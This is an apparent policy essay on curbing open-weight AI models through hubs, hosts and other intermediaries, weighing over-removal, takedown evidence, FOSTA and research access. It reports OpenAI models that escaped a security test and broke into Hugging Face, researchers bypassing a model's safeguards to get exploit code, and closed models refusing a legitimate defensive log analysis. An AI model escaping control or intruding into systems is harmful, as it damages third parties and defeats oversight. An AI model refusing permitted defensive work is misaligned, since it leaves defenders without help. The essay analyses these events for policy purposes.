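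The best argument against banning Chinese models is that none of these faults depends on where a model comes from. An American open model that helped with every scam would do the same damage. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes admitting any model to the American market if it passes tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. China already requires foreign and domestic developers to submit public AI services for approval, so Beijing could hardly call such a condition unfair. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, gave another reason to distrust a ban when he accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to "eliminate their open-source competition".

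The same article objects to using national-security powers to punish distillation and proposes taking such complaints to the International Trade Commission, which can keep infringing goods out of the country. That remedy probably would not work for downloads, because a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that the commission's power covers physical goods and not data sent over the internet.

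Testing is the better basis for a rule on hosts because it addresses the danger directly and would be easier to defend in court, but it depends on the government working quickly. British and American officials published a joint assessment of K3's cyber skills within days. CAISI had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release in January 2025, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months.

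## What enforcement through intermediaries costs openness

A law that punishes hubs and hosts for offering dangerous models also gives them a reason to refuse harmless ones. This is usually called over-removal, where an intermediary blocks lawful material to avoid its own legal or commercial risk.

### Why refusing is cheaper than checking

Suppose a developer uploads a model fine-tuned to find flaws in software, and the hub earns $200 a year from hosting it. Someone complains, and the hub's staff think there is a 2% chance that the model breaks the law, which would mean a $50,000 fine. Keeping the model has an expected cost of $1,000 and deleting it costs $200, so the hub deletes a model that its staff think is 98% likely to be lawful. A lawyer could check whether the model is lawful, but would charge more than the hub earns from it.

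The hub considers only its own gains and losses. Suppose the model is worth $100,000 a year to its users if it is lawful, and would cause $1 million of harm if it is not. Keeping it is worthwhile overall if the chance of illegality is below about 9%, but the hub will keep it only if the chance is below 0.4%. Raising the fine to $1 million, to match the harm, would widen this gap by lowering the hub's limit to 0.02%, because the hub would pay for all of the harm and still receive almost none of the benefit.

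The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) reviewed the research on takedowns and considers "if in doubt, take it down" a rational policy for such a company. It thinks small firms without lawyers are especially likely to adopt this policy.

### Evidence from copyright notices

Most of the evidence concerns copyright. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, a company that promptly removes material after a copyright holder complains can avoid liability for it. The person who posted the material can reply with a counter-notice.

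In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined a sample from 108 million removal requests, most of them to Google's search engine, and judged nearly 30% of the sample to be of questionable validity. In one request in 25, the material did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which would mean about 4.5 million mistaken requests in the full set. The sample contained about 1,800 requests, according to a summary of *The rise of the robo notice* (Karaganis and Urban, 2015), so the 4.5 million figure is extrapolated from roughly 75 requests.

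TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* reported that Google was acting on 97.5% of takedown requests. If that rate applied to the sample, Google honoured at least nine in ten of the questionable requests, even if every request it rejected was questionable.

However, the "questionable" category includes requests that were too vague and requests where the user might have had a fair-use defence, so a questionable request was not necessarily wrong. Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that the notices went mostly to Google, which also helped pay for the research. Urban and colleagues disclosed the gift and stated that no funder saw the results before publication. Google was also removing search results, which leaves the page itself online.

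Experiments give a clearer measure because the researchers know the complaint is false. In 2004 the Dutch group Bits of Freedom posted a famous nineteenth-century essay through ten internet providers, then claimed copyright in it under another name. Seven of the ten took the essay down, although its copyright had expired long before. A smaller test used an essay by John Stuart Mill and one provider each in Britain and the US. The British provider removed the essay without question. The American one first asked for the formal statements that US law requires, including one under penalty of perjury.

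Error rates also depend on who complains. Sharon Bar-Ziv and Niva Elkin-Koren studied requests to Google about 9,890 Israeli web addresses and found that 66% had nothing to do with copyright. Most of those came from a single abusive sender. Of the genuine copyright requests, at least 88% identified clear infringement and only 5% were probably mistaken. In an earlier study of notices to Google, 55% involved disputes between competitors. A hub that accepted complaints about distilled models could expect some from rival laboratories.

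Judging a model is harder than comparing a song with a recording, so hubs might make more mistakes than these companies did. But most of the companies that Urban and colleagues surveyed received few notices and still had people read them. A hub that removes a few models a month could also have people read its notices.

### Craigslist and FOSTA

FOSTA, a 2018 US law, exposes people who run websites to prison, whereas copyright notices expose a company to damages. The law narrowed websites' protection under Section 230 and made it a federal crime, punishable by up to ten years, to run a site with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

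Craigslist, a classified-advertising site, closed its entire US personals section within days of Congress passing the bill and before the president signed it. The section carried ordinary dating advertisements as well as disguised offers of sex. Craigslist said it could not take the risk without endangering its other services.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in 2021 that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new offence once in three years. A federal appeals court read the offence narrowly in 2023, more than five years after Craigslist had acted on the broadest reading. Nobody has a reliable count of the lawful advertisements that disappeared. FOSTA's wider effects are also hard to isolate, because officials seized Backpage, the largest site for such advertisements, under older laws in April 2018. The seizure cannot explain Craigslist's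 decision, because Craigslist acted before it.

### The June 2026 order to Anthropic

When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals in June 2026, the company cut off everyone because it could not check customers' nationality. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after Fable 5 and Mythos 5 launched. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, and gave no details of the security concern.

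The concern turned out to come from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, an open model from Moonshot, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit. If these results are right, anyone with a copy of K2.7 still had the ability that the order withheld from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic ran these tests when it wanted its product back on sale, but about 100 security leaders also called for the order to be reversed, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won’t defend open weights*.

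The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after a 19-day absence. By then, Anthropic had added a filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding.

Both models were closed, so the case is limited evidence about open ones. Anthropic could withdraw them in an evening and restore them within a day, but no order could have recalled K2.7, which was open. A mistaken order against an open model would therefore do much less harm to people who already had it.

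The case is better evidence of what a company does when it cannot tell which customers a ban covers. Hugging Face lets people download many models without an account, so a ban on supplying particular nationalities would probably lead it to block a model for everyone. Anthropic had strong reasons to fight the order because it was losing sales, and it had direct access to officials. A hub has far less reason to spend 19 days contesting an order over a model that someone else fine-tuned.

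### What people gain from open weights

Lower prices are the best-measured benefit of open models. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that closed models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for hosted models, cost about six times as much as open ones on average but still handled about 80% of the tokens. They estimated that customers could have saved about $24.8 billion in 2025 by switching wherever an open model was both cheaper and better. The estimate extrapolates from one marketplace and relies on benchmark scores, which may not reflect the reasons people pay more. Banning a few of the most capable open models would eliminate only part of this saving.

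There are good examples of research that depends on open weights, but no comparable total. Zhu and colleagues tested 210 pairs of models for common descent, which required the weights of every model. Hubs would need the same tests to enforce a ban, so they would be relying on tools that open release made possible.

Evidence on privacy comes mostly from practice. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to catch misuse, while someone who runs a model on their own machines need not send the data to anyone. Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) describes lawyers and investigators using open models for privileged or classified material, and for work that a regulator or court may later need to reproduce. Reproducing that work is difficult if a provider can change the model without notice.

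Local control matters most in countries with little hardware. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 survey that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered AI chips. Elsewhere, an organisation can run a small open model itself or send its data abroad. The June shutdown showed foreign customers the risk of sending data abroad.

The effect on competition is still largely theoretical. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, considers open models "inherently decelerationist" because he thinks they discourage investment in better ones. Stout (2026) answers in *Open Models, Closed Minds* that free software did not stop investment in computing. Linux copied much of what Windows did, and companies then made their money from phones and cloud services built on it. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because training an AI model can cost hundreds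 of millions of dollars and Linux required no such upfront spending.

### Do open models help defenders?

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), Microsoft's letter to Washington following Kimi K3, claims all these benefits but gives no figures for them. The letter had 25 signatories when it came out on 24 July, according to Fortune (2026), and more than 270 on 3 August. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or software to people who run open models, so they have as much money at stake as Anthropic, which did not sign.

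Some supporters of open release concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that more people can find and fix faults in an open model.

In July, for example, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but they blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. The models were Claude Opus and Fable, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The company switched to the Chinese open model GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own servers, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The attacker's data and the stolen passwords stayed on its systems during the analysis.

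The intruder was a group of OpenAI's closed models that had escaped from a security test. OpenAI had reduced their refusals for the test, so they had fewer restrictions than the models Hugging Face first tried to use in its defence. Anthropic deliberately sets its filters to block many requests that are probably harmless, because a wider margin catches more of the dangerous ones. This is a form of over-removal that affects individual requests, and Anthropic had just widened the margin because of the June order. It is not clear whether the new filter was the one that stopped Hugging Face.

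One incident cannot settle whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Hugging Face, which earns its money from open models, wrote that the incident was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. A closed provider could also have approved Hugging Face's security team in advance for a less restricted model, as Anthropic does for some organisations through Project Glasswing, but a company without that approval cannot wait for it after discovering a break-in.

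In the statement Anthropic published, Amodei agrees with much of the letter but not with its claims about safety. He thinks broad access is at least as likely to favour attackers as defenders. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence takes years. He wants tests before release to decide the question.

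The two sides are partly talking about different dangers. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within hours, and the model that finds the flaw can help write the repair. An attacker may still be faster, as when GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's fixes into working attacks before users had the updates. Vaccinating a population takes much longer than repairing software, even with a model's help. The letter's argument about defenders is therefore fairly strong for software but weak for biology, and a rule that treated both alike would be wrong for one of them.

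### Would mandatory testing amount to a ban?

Amodei opposes a ban on open models, but Masnick (2026) argues in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that Amodei's proposals on chips, distillation and safety tests would ban everything that makes those models good. Masnick considers distillation a form of learning, not theft. He also expects restrictions to lead the world to build its software on Chinese models, much as it once built the internet on Linux.

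Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* raises a more specific problem. Anthropic supports open models without dangerous capabilities, but the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year. If a closed model can pass a test for such skills because of its filters, but an open model can pass only by lacking the skills, the test would keep the best open models off the market.

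That would effectively ban the most capable open models, though Amodei accepts an exemption for less capable ones. The ban would not have to be permanent. He points to research on training a model in separable parts, which might let a developer leave out the dangerous parts. Moonshot tried a cruder version of this when it removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro, but the model kept most of its hacking skill. Until such methods work better, where a regulator sets the test's threshold matters more than whether the rule is called a ban.

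### Does restriction push use out of sight?

Gomes argues that if governments restrict open models without offering a supervised alternative, people will move to smuggled chips, foreign providers and private machines, where nobody can check what they do.

His evidence does not establish this. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025, which proves that some buyers evade controls but not that total use stayed the same. He cites the growth of Hugging Face to more than two million models, but the models were legal during that growth. He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using banned AI tools, but a ban can eliminate most of a company's use of a tool even if a few employees break it.

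A proper test would compare the use that a restriction stops with the use that reappears elsewhere. Let *d* be the share that reappears out of sight, and let *h* be how harmful that hidden use is, on average, compared with the original use. The restriction reduces harm only if:

*d* × *h* < 1

About one in ten of the models of real people that Civitai deleted turned up on Hugging Face. If the number of models is a rough stand-in for use, *d* was about 0.1. The deletion therefore reduced harm unless the hidden use was at least ten times as harmful as average use before the deletion. That is possible, because people who go to the trouble of finding a banned model are not a random sample of users. If the tenth who moved included everyone who meant harm, *h* would be 10 and the deletion would not have reduced harm.

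Evidence from other cases is mixed. Traffic to Kiwi Farms halved and its main rival did not grow, which counts against Gomes. The Government Accountability Office's report on FOSTA supports him, since investigators told its auditors that evidence had become harder to collect after sites moved abroad. Stout cites a study of America's 2007 export controls on China, which found that imports of the restricted goods fell at first, but the affected Chinese companies and their suppliers then spent more on research and filed more patents in the same technologies.

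The argument also fits some intermediaries better than others. An inference host can log its customers' queries, so driving those customers away loses information. A hub learns almost nothing about a model after someone downloads it, so removing the file loses very little.

Data from before and after a real restriction could settle much of this. If the United States barred companies from hosting K3, researchers could compare the drop in hosted requests with changes in downloads, server rentals and traffic to foreign hosts. Small increases would be strong evidence against Gomes's broader claim, particularly if attacks using the model also fell. His narrower claim is easier to accept. He agrees that limits can reduce real risks, especially for extreme capabilities, but thinks the benefit depends on giving lawful users a supervised alternative.

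### Where a wrong refusal costs most

| Control point | Who loses from a wrong refusal | What they can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip suppliers | A laboratory, for all its models | Use older or slower chips |
| Cloud providers | Customers who cannot buy their own chips | Try another provider, unless the law binds all of them |
| Locked chips | The developer and every possible user | Wait for the keyholders |
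| Registers | Small or anonymous developers | Supply more information, perhaps including a name |
| Model hubs | Developers of little-known models | Upload elsewhere and lose most of the audience |
| Inference hosts | Customers without large servers | Switch hosts or rent a server |
| Payment companies | Everyone who uses the business | Find a costlier processor |

A mistaken refusal would do the most harm with locked chips, because a developer whose keyholders refuse could not publish elsewhere. Payment companies are the least precise enforcers. Itch.io hid free games along with paid ones, and Civitai lost models that nobody had ever paid for by card. A mistake by one hub or host does less harm because users can go elsewhere, but for the same reason its refusal does little to stop a determined releaser. If a government closed the alternatives to make refusals effective, every mistaken refusal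 would do more harm.

Filtering requests at an inference host partly avoids this trade-off. The host can block some requests and answer others, and the customer can still download the weights. A hub could similarly turn off a model's demo while leaving its weights available, which would preserve researchers' access but stop only casual misuse.

### Safeguards against wrongful refusals

A narrow threshold prevents the most mistakes for the least effort. At a 1% error rate, a rule that covered only the 500 most capable models would produce five wrong matches, compared with 29,000 if it covered everything on Hugging Face. Fine-tuned versions of those 500 models would add more wrong matches, but most small models would never be reviewed. Mishcon de Reya supports thresholds based on capability but does not think AI laboratories should set them alone.

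Appeals are a limited remedy. In a survey by the legal scholar Jon Penney, only 34% of 1,296 people said they would challenge a takedown they believed was wrong, and women were less willing than men. People may appeal more often in practice. In a French government survey, 58% of people whose upload a platform had blocked challenged the latest decision, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. About a third of the blocked users therefore got their material back, but some of the others may have been wrongly blocked.

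Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec tested a way to change the platform's incentives. In their experiment, a user paid a deposit to take a dispute to an outside body, and the platform bore the cost if the user won. Platforms then removed less and judged more cases correctly. Such a charge works only if enough users appeal. In the earlier example, suppose the hub had to pay $2,000 whenever it lost an appeal. If every wronged developer appealed and won, deleting the model would cost an expected $2,160, and the hub would keep it. If only 34% appealed, deleting it would cost about $870, which is less than the $1,000 risk of keeping it, so the hub would still delete it.

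Requiring a court order addresses the cause of the problem, because a hub that is liable only for disobeying a judge has no reason to guess what is illegal. Brazil adopted roughly this rule for most online content in 2014, but its Supreme Court found it partly unconstitutional in June 2025 because it left people too exposed to serious harm. Court orders can also be too slow for models, since users copied WizardLM 2 within a day of its release. One compromise is to let officials impose a short emergency block if they state the danger in writing and a judge confirms the block within days. The June order to Anthropic met neither condition. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but it asked for a process "grounded in technical facts".

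The usual copyright remedy would be risky here. Under American law, a company generally restores material 10 to 14 working days after a counter-notice unless the complainant sues. A hub can take down a song it restored by mistake, but taking down a model wouldn't undo its release. A hub should therefore keep a seriously disputed file offline until the appeal is decided, which makes a firm deadline for that decision even more important.

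Research exemptions need similar care because the weights can leak, as LLaMA's did about a week after Meta released them to approved researchers. Giving researchers hosted access with fewer filters is safer than giving them the weights, but it lacks the privacy that Hugging Face needed. Standing approval for known security teams would at least spare them from applying during an attack.

Hubs should also publish a record of the model files they refuse to host. Researchers could study copyright takedowns because Google and others sent the notices they received to Lumen, a public archive. A similar record for models could list each file's hash, the reason for refusal and the result of any appeal, without offering the file itself.

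Gomes proposes that restrictions expire unless the authorities renew them, which suits AI because rare abilities soon become common. A one-year limit on a model with K3's hacking skills might expire without harm once laptops could run an equally capable model. A model that could guide someone through making a pandemic virus would need a much longer restriction, because better chips will not shorten the time it takes to vaccinate a country.
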